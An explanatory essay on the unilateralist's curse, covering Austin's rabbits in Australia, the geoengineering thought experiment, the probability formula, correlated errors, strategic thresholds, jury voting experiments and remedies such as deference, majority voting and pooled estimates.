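# The unilateralist's curse and norms of deference for irreversible actions

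## The argument and the situations it covers

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people, organisations or states can each take the same step, the step affects everyone, and none of them needs the others' consent. Because judgment is fallible, they will disagree about whether the step is a good idea, and the one who thinks best of it will act. Harmful steps therefore happen more often than they would if the group decided together, even when nobody means any harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) set out the argument as a working paper of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), appeared in the journal *Social Epistemology*. It proposes a remedy, the principle of conformity, under which actors in this position should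 be less ready to act alone.

### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues' plainest historical example is the European rabbit in Australia. By their account, the country had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two brought over from England. He supposedly remarked that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". The three philosophers quote this from a 2007 *National Geographic* article, so the remark may have changed in retelling. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

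Geneticists have since disagreed about whether the invasion goes back to one man. Iannella, Peacock and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic perspectives on the historical introduction of the European rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus)*, compared 18 Australian rabbit populations at 7,617 points in the genome. They found three broad regional clusters and a number of very local lineages, and concluded that settlers had introduced the invasive rabbits several times, independently. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, came to the opposite view. They sequenced the protein-coding genes of 187 rabbits, including 62 from the Australian mainland, wild rabbits from Britain and France, and several domestic breeds. Of the 62 mainland rabbits, 57 fell into one genetic group, though they came from places thousands of kilometres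 apart. The other five came from Sydney and a nearby national park. The main group's genetic diversity fell with distance from Barwon Park, Austin's estate, and its closest British relatives lived in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught rabbits for him.

Alves and colleagues attribute the disagreement to sampling. The earlier team had no rabbits from the ancestral populations, and a population that spreads quickly from one point will split into regional groups even without a second shipment. That reading seems better supported, although, as the 2022 team concedes, a sample of 62 animals could easily miss small colonies of other descent.

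So the traditional story survives, but Austin was far from the first to introduce rabbits. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, collected nearly 300 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits between 1788 and 1900, and more than 90 of these predate his release. Most of the mainland releases failed. Peacock and Abbott's proposed explanation is predation by quolls, small marsupials that were then abundant. Alves and colleagues instead point to the rabbits' ancestry. The earlier imports were mostly domestic animals, tame and sometimes floppy-eared, while Austin's were partly wild, and they know of no other explicit record of wild rabbits being released on the mainland.

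This limits what the example can show. Dozens of people had already brought in rabbits, and after seventy years of colonies that mostly stayed put, "little harm" must have looked like a sensible estimate. There is no sign that other settlers had considered wild rabbits in particular and decided against them. Wild rabbits were just hard to get. A relative recalled that the family could find only six near home and made up the number with seven from the villagers' hutches. Austin also wanted something to shoot. His release is a very good illustration of how one person's choice can settle a matter for a continent, but a weak illustration of the other half of the curse, in which one well-meaning judgment overrides the well-meaning judgments of others.

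### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes a simpler situation than any of its examples. Several actors can each take an action, and only one of them has to do so for it to happen. The action has the same value whoever takes it, and each actor wants to take it if and only if it would do more good than harm to everyone together. Nobody knows whether it would, so each actor estimates the action's value and acts on that estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent of one another.

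Suppose the step is mildly harmful. The average of the estimates will be near the true value, below zero, so a group that followed its average would not take the step. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many honest guesses is usually too high, by a margin that grows with the number of guessers. Even if most of the group thinks the step is worse than it is, their extra caution does not restrain the one member who thinks it harmless. When the step is good, acting on the highest estimate causes little trouble, since one or two timid actors can hold back and somebody else will still go ahead.

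Bostrom and colleagues give an invented case that fits these conditions more closely than the rabbits do. In it, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can now cool the earth on its own by releasing sulphate aerosols, a form of geoengineering. Each nation decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and starts its programme, and the global average temperature falls by almost a degree.

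The nineteen nations made no mistake in this story, but their decision has no effect, because declining to spray does not stop another nation from spraying. A vote would have gone nineteen to one against. The story leaves open whether the twentieth nation was wrong. The curse is a claim about what happens over many such cases, and in any single case the lone dissenter may have seen something the others missed. Still, the dissenter has a reason for doubt, since nineteen others considered the same question with no worse intentions and reached the opposite conclusion.

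A real case with better motives than Austin's occurred in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Until then, it seems, only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The magazine's staff, who had pieced it together, thought that this secrecy fuelled the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a security elite. They argued openly that the gain from publishing outweighed the help it might give to countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether they were wrong. Journalists often face smaller versions of this choice, such as whether to name a suspect whom the police have not yet charged, or whether to report a celebrity's suicide when the report may prompt imitation. One outlet is enough to make the fact public, so the more newsrooms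 hold it, the more likely it is to come out.

### The winner's curse, and some problems that look similar

The idea comes from auction theory. Suppose five firms bid for a crate whose contents will sell for £100, and none of them can look inside. They guess £70, £85, £100, £115 and £130. The guesses average £100, but if each firm bids what it guessed, the one that guessed £130 wins the crate and loses £30. Economists call this the winner's curse. Winning is a sign that the bidder has overestimated, and the more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them has overestimated badly.

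Bostrom and colleagues describe the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse as having the same basic structure, but say the participants have different goals and face different kinds of decision. A bidder wants the crate if it is worth the price to that bidder, whereas an actor in a unilateralist situation (one in which each member of a group can take, or block, a step whatever the others think) asks whether the step would be good for everybody. As a result, an overoptimistic bidder bears the loss and has some reason to bid lower next time. If the nation in the aerosol story is overoptimistic, the harm falls on the whole planet, and the nation may feel only a small part of it.

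The curse differs from several more familiar ways groups go wrong because the actors aim at the common good. In a race for profit, a company may rush out a dangerous product to keep a rival from getting the sales, knowing quite well that the world would be better without it. Free-riding produces too little of a good thing because each party hopes somebody else will do the work, whereas in the pure unilateralist case no one is trying to shift a burden onto anyone. A poisoner may estimate the harm accurately and want it. One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that everybody suddenly learns the true value of the step. The well-meaning actors in a unilateralist situation would drop a harmful project at once, but the company and the poisoner would carry on, and the free-rider would still leave the work to others.

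General optimism is also a separate problem. It would mislead an actor even if no one else could take the action, whereas the curse requires only that individuals' judgments vary, not that any of them is biased.

In practice, motives are mixed. A researcher who publishes a risky result for the public's benefit also gets credit for it, and Bostrom and colleagues remark that science rewards originality and being first. In a note to the working paper, they say that self-interest can also cause harm, either because an actor's interests diverge from everyone else's or because the actor overestimates even the private gain. Advice to distrust one's own optimism helps with honest error and with overestimated private gain, but it doesn't help when interests diverge. A rule designed to correct the curse can therefore be sound and still leave much of a real problem unsolved.

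### Steps that cannot be undone

Bostrom and colleagues say that the unilateralist's curse also applies, in a milder form, to steps that people can reverse. Undoing a mistake takes time and money, and harm may come before anyone notices the mistake. Actors who disagree may also keep undoing each other's steps, but the group gets another chance to decide.

An irreversible step removes that chance, as Austin's rabbits show. Three years after the shipment landed, the rabbits at Barwon Park numbered in the thousands, and in 1865 Austin reported that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. According to Alves and colleagues, the animals then advanced by about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest spread on record for an introduced mammal. In 1950 the authorities released a lethal myxoma virus from South America, which cut rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent, according to *Quantifying resistance to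 myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Within two years the virologist Frank Fenner had found that milder strains were appearing and that the surviving rabbits were evolving resistance. Landholders still poison rabbits and rip up their warrens, but none of these efforts has reversed Austin's decision. According to estimates in *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release with pindone*, rabbits cost agriculture more than A$200 million a year and affect 322 threatened native species.

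A group that holds back from an irreversible action can change its mind later, but once one member has released the rabbits or published the secret, the others have nothing left to decide. To prevent the action, every actor has to hold back each time the question comes up. A long record of restraint is therefore less reassuring than it looks if many actors can still act.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A vaccine that arrives after an epidemic, for example, comes too late to protect the people who fell ill. When delay permanently rules out an option, the person who insists on delay is the one taking the irreversible step.

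### Spoiler cases

When a step needs everybody's cooperation, any one actor can sometimes stop it. The actor with the lowest estimate of the step's value then decides the outcome, and the group takes good steps too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. The working paper illustrated it with a Norse myth, in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world will weep for him, and one giantess refuses. The 2016 article added the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a non-procedural resolution. The Soviet Union used its veto in the Council's early years to keep new states out of the UN. The United States has vetoed resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have vetoed resolutions on the conflict in Syria.

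Much of this is plainly national interest, as the article acknowledges, and to that extent the veto is an impure example for the same reason as Austin's hunting. Still, states usually defend their vetoes by appeal to the common good. When the United States blocked a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Taken at face value, this is the kind of judgment the argument is about, because one member's pessimistic estimate prevailed over the other members' more hopeful ones.

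Vetoes are also less final than releases, since the supporters of a blocked resolution can bring it back. The two problems are still connected, because requiring everyone's consent, an obvious way to stop one party from acting alone, lets one party block action. If the twenty nations in the aerosol example signed a treaty that banned spraying without unanimous consent, an optimistic nation could no longer cool the planet on its own, but any nation could prevent the cooling, even if the other nineteen had good reason to think it would save a great many lives.

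## How the risk grows with the number of actors

The rabbit and aerosol examples show that one optimist can decide for everyone. The chance that a group contains such an optimist depends on its size, how badly its members tend to misjudge, and how harmful the step is. Bostrom and colleagues combine these factors in a short formula, which also makes clear what the main objection to their argument is about.

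### The formula

Let V* be the true value of the step to everyone together, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V* plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from the same distribution. F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

A naive actor acts whenever its own estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, the estimate comes out positive only when the error is larger than −V*, the amount needed to lift the estimate past zero. The chance that one naive actor wrongly favours the step is therefore

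p = 1 − F(−V*).

For a harmful step not to happen, all N actors have to avoid this mistake. Each avoids it with probability 1 − p, and since the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues mostly assume that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so one unit of value is the size of a typical misjudgment. A single actor will take an action with V* = −1 only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16% of the time. Two actors both refrain with probability 0.841 × 0.841, or 0.708, so the chance that at least one acts is 29%. The table extends the calculation to more actors and adds a less harmful action and a more harmful one.

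| Number of naive actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

The 2016 article describes the middle column as "passing 50% for just four agents". The probability is in fact just under 50% with four actors and passes 50% with five.

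The worse the step, the more actors it takes for the risk to pass 50%. It takes 31 actors when V* = −2 and 514 when V* = −3. But V* is measured relative to the size of the actors' errors, so the low risks in the table's right-hand column don't necessarily apply to disasters. If people's guesses about a new technology vary as widely as the harm it might do, a catastrophic step can have a V* of −1 or even −0.5. Better evidence shrinks the errors and moves the same step toward the right-hand column, where the risk is lower.

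A larger group is less likely to miss a good step. If V* = +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but five actors all hold back only about once in 10,000 tries. This advantage does not make up for the harm from taking more bad steps if half of all possible steps are worth +1 and half −1. In that case, one actor gains 0.34 per step on average, out of a possible 0.5, while five naive actors gain 0.21 and twenty gain 0.02. With twenty actors, nearly every step happens, good or bad, so the gains and losses almost cancel out.

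Bostrom and colleagues call this the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that groups judge better as they grow if their members are right more often than not and their errors are uncorrelated. The average of twenty estimates of the V* = −1 step would be positive only about four times in a million, but the highest of the twenty would be positive 97% of the time. By acting separately, the twenty actors waste nearly all of the excellent information they have between them.

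In the notes to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the risk approaches certainty as the number of actors, N, grows. This holds for any distribution of errors, unless errors have an upper limit and the action is so bad that even the largest error could not make it look worthwhile. If the actors are all somewhat pessimistic, the risk is lower for a group of a given size. Over some range the curse may even help by offsetting the group's excessive caution, though Bostrom and colleagues suspect such cases are rare.

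### Errors that actors share

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that actors err independently. Real actors read the same papers, learned the subject from the same teachers and often talk to each other, so their errors will tend to be correlated. In the extreme case, every actor makes exactly the same error, so five actors pose the same risk as one, and the risk for V* = −1 falls from 58% back to 16%.

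For cases in between, one can split each error into a part common to all actors and a private part. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses a model of this type to simulate panels of advisers. With five actors at V* = −1, a correlation of 0.2 between errors lowers the risk from 58% to 51%. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 41%, and one of 0.8 to about 30%. The risk still grows with the number of actors, but more slowly. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 65% for twenty actors, compared with 97% if their errors were independent.

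Overlap among the actors' errors reduces the curse fairly modestly. The errors have to overlap a great deal before the curse becomes negligible, and how much they overlap in a given case is usually unknown.

Shared errors also make it more likely that everyone is wrong at once. The simulation covered panels of fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all fourteen would be wrong together about once in twenty million questions. This happened about once in 2,000 questions when the correlation was 0.2, and about once in 66 when it was 0.5. A group with correlated errors has fewer lone optimists, but when it is wrong there may be no dissenter to warn it, and consulting more of its members would not help much.

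### What a strategic actor would do

Whatever the size of its error, a naive actor also makes the mistake of treating its estimate as the only one.

A strategic actor recognises that its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise somebody else will act anyway. If everyone else does hold back, their estimates are probably unfavourable. The actor should therefore estimate the value of acting on the assumption that it is the only one in favour, and act only if that value is still positive. Bidders who understand the winner's curse similarly bid less than they think the item is worth, which economists call bid shading.

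Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious such an actor should be. They assume that the values of possible steps and the errors in estimating them both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every actor goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds the same threshold T. If a step has value V, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds T is 1 − F(T − V)^N. The expected value of using T is the average of V times this chance over all possible values V, weighted by how common each V is. The best threshold is the T that makes this average largest.

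The best threshold for a lone actor is zero. It rises to 0.54 for two actors, 1 for four and, by the same calculation, about 1.13 for five. At V* = −1, at least one of five naive actors goes ahead 58% of the time, compared with 8% if all five use a threshold of 1.13. But with the higher threshold, the group also misses about 5% of actions worth +1, which naive actors almost never miss.

These figures depend on assumptions that seldom hold outside the model. All the actors know how many of them there are, how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that everyone uses the same threshold. Changing the last assumption can change the best threshold considerably. Suppose that four of the five actors are naive and only the fifth thinks strategically. If the four naive actors don't act, all their estimates must be below zero, which is much stronger evidence against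 acting than four cautious actors' estimates being below 1.13. The fifth actor should then act only if its own estimate is above 3.

Strategic caution works when nearly everyone practises it, so one actor adopting it alone would hardly help. The other four would still act on their own estimates, and even if the fifth never acted, the risk would fall only from 58% to 50%.

### Why following one's own judgment is not an equilibrium

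The threshold calculation starts from what would be best for the group. One can reach a similar conclusion by asking whether naive behaviour is an equilibrium, which in game theory is a set of strategies that nobody has a reason to depart from, given what the others are doing. When every actor cares only about the common good, naive behaviour is generally not an equilibrium once there are three or more actors.

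The reasoning comes from work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty. A juror who privately leans towards innocence may conclude that eleven people can't all have misread the evidence, and vote guilty too. If everyone reasons this way, unanimity protects the innocent much less, and the paper shows that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even rise with the size of the jury.

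In a unilateralist situation, an action is avoided only if everyone who could take it refrains, just as a defendant is convicted only if every juror votes guilty. Bostrom and colleagues give the invented example of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a variant that spreads through the air. Each scientist could make the discovery public, so it stays secret only if all of them keep quiet.

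Suppose there are fifteen scientists, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and wrongly publishing is as harmful as wrongly withholding. Each scientist privately gets a favourable or an unfavourable impression, which is right 75% of the time. If they all act on their impressions, a bad paper stays secret only when all fifteen are right, which has a probability of 0.75^15, or 1.3%, so a bad paper is published about 99% of the time.

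Suppose one scientist has a favourable impression and knows that the others act on theirs. Her choice matters only if the other fourteen have stayed silent, which means their impressions were all unfavourable. Each impression shifts the odds by a factor of three, and hers cancels one of the fourteen, so the odds against publication are 3^13 to 1, or about 1.6 million to one. She should therefore keep quiet.

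But the others can work this out as well. If all fifteen keep quiet whatever they think, the scientist learns nothing about their impressions from their silence. She then has only her own impression to go on, which is right 75% of the time, so she should publish after all.

Neither rule is stable, so the strategies have to lie somewhere in between. Let each scientist with a favourable impression publish with probability r, and let those with unfavourable impressions stay silent. A given scientist then stays silent with probability 1 − 0.75r if publication would be good, and 1 − 0.25r if it would be bad. For a scientist with a favourable impression, the odds that publication is good, given that the other fourteen are silent, are

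3 × ((1 − 0.75r) / (1 − 0.25r))^14.

She is willing to decide at random only if these odds are even. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives r = 0.145, so each favourably inclined scientist publishes about 15% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues had already made a similar point in a note to their 2013 working paper, where they wrote that if a green light is correct 75% of the time, several actors do better if each acts on it only some of the time, and less often as their number grows.

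| Fifteen scientists, each right 75% of the time | Bad paper appears | Good paper never appears |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 98.7% | almost never |
| Mixed equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% |
| One scientist decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Strategic reasoning more than halves the risk of a bad publication and stops that risk from growing with the group. In the mixed equilibrium, a bad paper appears 44% of the time with three scientists, 43% with fifteen and 42% in the limit of a very large group, whereas in the first table the risk rises steadily towards certainty.

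Fifteen clever, selfless scientists who can't talk to each other make the wrong decision 30% of the time, averaged over good and bad papers. Any one of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time. A majority vote, which uses all fifteen impressions, would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The balance also depends on the stakes. If publishing a bad paper does twice as much damage as losing a good one, the same calculation gives r = 0.056. The bad paper then appears 19% of the time, and the good one is lost 52% of the time. This may well be the right trade for a step that can't be undone, but it shows that silence is a crude way to pool opinions.

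### Whether people reason this way

All of this assumes that people notice that the others' silence is evidence. In experiments they often fail to.

Most of the evidence comes from the winner's curse. In *Cursed Rationalizability*, Cohen and Li (2026) re-examine a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer makes a single bid for a company. The seller knows the company's value, but the buyer knows only the range in which it lies. The company is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. The seller, played by a computer, accepts any bid that is at least as high as the company's value to the seller. Acceptance is therefore bad news for the buyer, because it rules out the higher values.

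In one version the company was worth between 1.50 and 6.00 to the seller. A buyer who ignores what the seller's acceptance implies about that value will assume the average, 3.75, and bid 3.56. A buyer who takes it into account will bid 3.00. In another version, with a range of 0.50 to 1.00, the same oversight leads to a bid of 0.81, which is below the best bid of 1.00. In a control version both kinds of reasoning lead to a bid of 2.00.

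Buyers overbid in the first version and underbid in the second, both times by more than the oversight predicts. In the control version they bid roughly the right amount. A simple love of winning can't explain this, because it would have raised bids in all the versions.

Cohen and Li describe an experiment by Charness and Levin (2009) that replaced the seller with a card the bidder turned over, so bidders didn't have to consider what another person was thinking. People still overbid, but most of the overbidding went away when the experimenters reworded a simplified version as a plain choice between lotteries. The overbidding seems to come more from trouble reasoning about something that hasn't happened yet, such as having a bid accepted, than from trouble guessing what other people know.

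Cohen and Li call this mistake cursed reasoning. Cursed players may predict others' behaviour quite accurately, but they respond as if it had no connection with the facts. In one of their examples, conditions are good with probability 3/4, and a well-informed player joins a venture only when conditions are good. A second player, who can't see the conditions, gains 1 by joining if the first player is in. If the first player is out, the second loses 1 by joining in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

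The first player stays out only when conditions are bad, so joining is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5, or −0.5. A cursed player knows that the first player will stay out a quarter of the time but does not connect this with bad conditions. It therefore estimates the loss in that case as 2, the average of 1 and 5 weighted by 3/4 and 1/4. It values joining at 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2, or +0.25, and joins. A scientist makes the same error when she knows that her colleagues have kept quiet but doesn't ask why.

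Experience helps bidders, but slowly. Cohen and Li cite auctions in which two bidders each saw half of the information about an item's value. Inexperienced bidders bid almost exactly as cursed players would. Experienced bidders moved towards the equilibrium bids but remained closer to the cursed ones. In another experiment, managers of construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students. Cohen and Li suggest that the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade but did not apply them in the laboratory. This is discouraging for irreversible actions, which people mostly face once and without such rules.

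The jury experiments are more encouraging. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people vote under a majority or unanimity rule, with or without discussion beforehand. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts.

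The groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. It predicted more convictions of the innocent under unanimity than under majority rule, but Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer. They could explain both results only by allowing for errors in individual votes.

Later work has mostly confirmed that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* adds to this evidence, using larger juries and a stricter standard of proof than earlier experiments. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) removed the stated probabilities that subjects usually receive, because real jurors don't have them, and still found strategic voting.

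It isn't obvious why people manage this in juries but fail in auctions. One possible reason is that the unanimity rule in the jury experiments makes it fairly clear that a person's vote matters only if everyone else agrees. An ordinary unilateralist situation has no such rule, and an actor may not even know that there are other actors.

### How far the objection succeeds

One objection is that well-meaning actors would escape the curse if they understood their situation. This is right about the formula, because the rise from 16% to 97% assumes that each actor follows its own estimate and ignores what the others' inaction implies. Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors can manage the curse without communicating, but they doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

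Charness and Levin complain that economists use "winner's curse" for both the losses of bidders who ignore what winning implies about an item's value and the gap between the item's average value and its average value to whoever wins it, which exists even when every bidder is perfectly rational. The unilateralist's curse has a similar ambiguity. Strategic reasoning can correct the actors' mistake, but it can't give them each other's information. In the fifteen-scientist case, scientists who reason strategically but separately are still wrong 30% of the time, compared with less than 2% if they pool their information.

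Jury theory supports the same conclusion. According to *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, once the model allows for communication or mistrials, there are general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. Unanimity did badly in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model largely because the jurors could not communicate.

The strategic solution also works poorly when scientists misjudge how many of them there are or how independent their judgments are. In a group of five, the equilibrium has each favourably inclined scientist publish 43% of the time. If twenty scientists follow that strategy because they each believe there are only five, a bad paper appears 90% of the time, compared with about 43% if they had counted correctly. Shared errors can instead make scientists too timid. In a group of fifteen, if the other fourteen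 all relied on the same misleading study, their silence is much weaker evidence than fourteen independent opinions, and a scientist who treats it as fourteen will be too reluctant to publish.

So the objection shows that large numbers of well-intentioned actors need not lead to disaster, but most of the practical worry remains. The experiments suggest that it is better to start by assuming that people who face such a choice for the first time will act naively, and one strategic actor among naive ones changes little.

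The strategic argument is useful to an individual even when the numbers are unknown. Someone about to take an irreversible step can ask why nobody else with the same information has taken it. If others considered it and declined, their restraint should weigh heavily, but their inaction is no evidence if nobody else thought of the step or nobody else could have taken it.

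## Proposed remedies: sharing information, deferring, voting

One cautious actor among naive ones changes little, so a remedy has to reach most of the group. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity for actors in a unilateralist situation who care about the common good. Under this principle, these actors should become less likely to act alone, or to block something alone, by just enough to remove the curse on average.

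The principle sets a target but doesn't specify how to reach it. A rule "lifts the curse" if, when every member of a group follows it, the curse does not on average make the group act too often or too rarely. The group could still be wrong in a particular case, but its mistakes would no longer be biased in one direction.

Bostrom and colleagues sort the possible methods into three models. Under collective deliberation, the actors share what they know and try to agree. Under meta-rationality, each actor corrects its own estimate to account for the others' disagreement. Under moral deference, each actor keeps its opinion but leaves the decision to the group, or to someone the group accepts.

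How much extra conformity a group needs depends on how much it already has. Freitas-Groff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, points out that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse justifies. If so, deliberately conforming more would be too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this can happen, and that people are now grateful for many of history's mavericks. In their working paper, they compare correcting only one of two opposite biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. They suspect that science today has little bias left against acting alone, but they offer no measurement of this.

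### Sharing information and beliefs

The obvious first remedy is for the actors to share information. In the model from the previous section, when V* = −1, five actors who pool their estimates and act only if the average is positive take the harmful action 1.3% of the time, compared with 58% for five naive actors. No other rule in the model does as well, because the average uses everything the actors know.

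Real groups often can't share what they know and reach agreement. Talking takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes the disputed action is disclosure itself. A scientist who has made an airborne HIV variant, for example, can't ask many colleagues whether to reveal it without revealing it. Even people who have read the same briefing and argued for days may disagree about whether a project is worth the risk.

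In theory, reasonable people should not keep disagreeing like this. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior probabilities and update them rationally cannot "agree to disagree". If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal.

Aumann's agreement theorem works because a rational person's opinion is evidence. Suppose two scientists both start by thinking that publication is as likely to be good as bad. Each then gets a private impression that is right 75% of the time, and one impression is favourable while the other is unfavourable. The first scientist now puts the probability that publication is good at 75%, and the second puts it at 25%. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's impression. The two impressions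 cancel out, so both scientists return to 50% without discussing any details.

If everyone reached the same estimate, no actor would be more optimistic than the rest, and the curse would vanish. But agreement doesn't guarantee that the group has used all its information. Suppose two people each toss a coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the coins match. Both answer 50%, though they could settle the question by showing each other their coins.

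The theorem also rarely applies outside the model. A virologist and a security analyst may start with different views of how often attackers succeed, and exchanging probabilities does not remove that difference. Each also has to trust that the other is rational and is reporting their probability honestly, but an actor who badly wants to go ahead has some reason to inflate the figure. Bostrom and colleagues add that people may deceive themselves about how well they take other opinions into account.

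Strategic actors can also apply meta-rationality without communicating, by adopting a higher threshold for acting. But that threshold is hard to calculate, and the value of a real initiative seldom comes as a single number that people could compare with it.

### Deferring in action

Moral deference requires less of people's reasoning, because an actor may go on believing that everyone else is wrong as long as it does not act on that belief. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought".

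The working paper compares holding back from an action that seems beneficial to accepting an authority, as the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes it. On Raz's account, a person should normally accept an authority if doing so leads them to act better, by their own reasons, than following their own judgment would. An actor who wants to do good, and who knows that lone optimists usually do harm, has that kind of reason to defer. Bostrom and colleagues say that a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, could treat a deference norm as a genuine moral rule. Others could treat it as a guide to doing what is right on other grounds.

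Bostrom and colleagues begin with a deliberately silly norm in which the tallest person able to take the step decides and everyone else holds back. As long as tall people are no more optimistic than short ones, this removes the bias, because the outcome depends on one person's estimate instead of the highest of many. The risk of taking the V* = −1 step falls to 16% and stays there no matter how many shorter people join the group.

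A norm that the tallest actor decides needs no discussion, though each actor has to know whether a taller one exists. It also ignores what everybody else knows, gives no protection if the tallest person is reckless, and has no chance of wide acceptance. It is useful as a benchmark because even this arbitrary choice of decision-maker removes the curse, and a serious procedure should do better.

A more realistic norm is to defer to existing laws and customs, if general obedience to them would lift the curse. This norm is the easiest to adopt because people already accept many of these institutions. The institutions need not be legal ones. In 2001 and 2002, researchers published papers on an engineered mousepox virus that overcame mice's genetic resistance and on poliovirus made without a natural template. Some people thought the papers could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific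 journals then agreed to screen submissions for results open to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. Bostrom and colleagues think this voluntary procedure may have helped lift the curse.

Deferring to institutions works badly across borders. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides for the world. Deference would still lower the risk in the model, since a thousand laboratories in five countries would pose the risk of five actors instead of a thousand, but the risk would remain high, at 58%. The institution may also be biased, in which case deference spreads its bias to people who might have judged better.

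Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they halted recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues propose a more general norm of majority voting, under which each actor should press for a vote among those able to take the action, obey the result and encourage others to do the same. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so a wildly optimistic member has no more influence than a mildly optimistic one. Most people also already regard voting as fair.

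Voting requires the actors to identify one another, communicate, and accept the result when they lose. If one of the five votes but acts on its own estimate whatever the result, the chance that the group takes the V* = −1 step rises from 3% to 17%, about the same as if that member decided alone. With two such members, the chance is 29%. Even a partial agreement is therefore worth having, unlike strategic caution practised by only one actor.

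Under the last norm, an actor imagines a vote and goes ahead only if it judges that a majority of those able to take the step would approve. Nobody has to talk, so the norm suits actors who can't safely reveal what they know. But each actor has to guess other people's views, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people may overestimate how many others agree with them. They still expect the norm to help somewhat, as long as the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic.

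That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because an actor in the model who knows only its own estimate has no reason to think that estimate is unusual. If the estimate is positive, the best guess is that most others are positive too, so the actor expects to win the imagined vote and goes ahead, as a naive actor would. The norm changes behaviour only when the actor has outside evidence about the others. The twentieth nation in the aerosol example has strong evidence, because nineteen others have already declined. A scientist who has heard colleagues' worries has some evidence, but someone working in secret, who might need the norm most, may have none.

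Bostrom and colleagues expect the best arrangement to combine several of these norms, depending on which laws exist and how easily the actors can communicate.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares the rules for five actors whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the average gain per proposed step if half the steps are worth +1 and half −1. A group that always knew the truth would gain 0.5 on average.

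| Rule | Harmful step taken (V* = −1) | Good step taken (V* = +1) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% | 0.21 |
| One named actor decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 |
| Each acts only above a threshold of 1.13 | 8.0% | 94.9% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.47 |
| Four of five must agree | 0.3% | 81.9% | 0.41 |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.21 |
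| Pooled average | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.49 |

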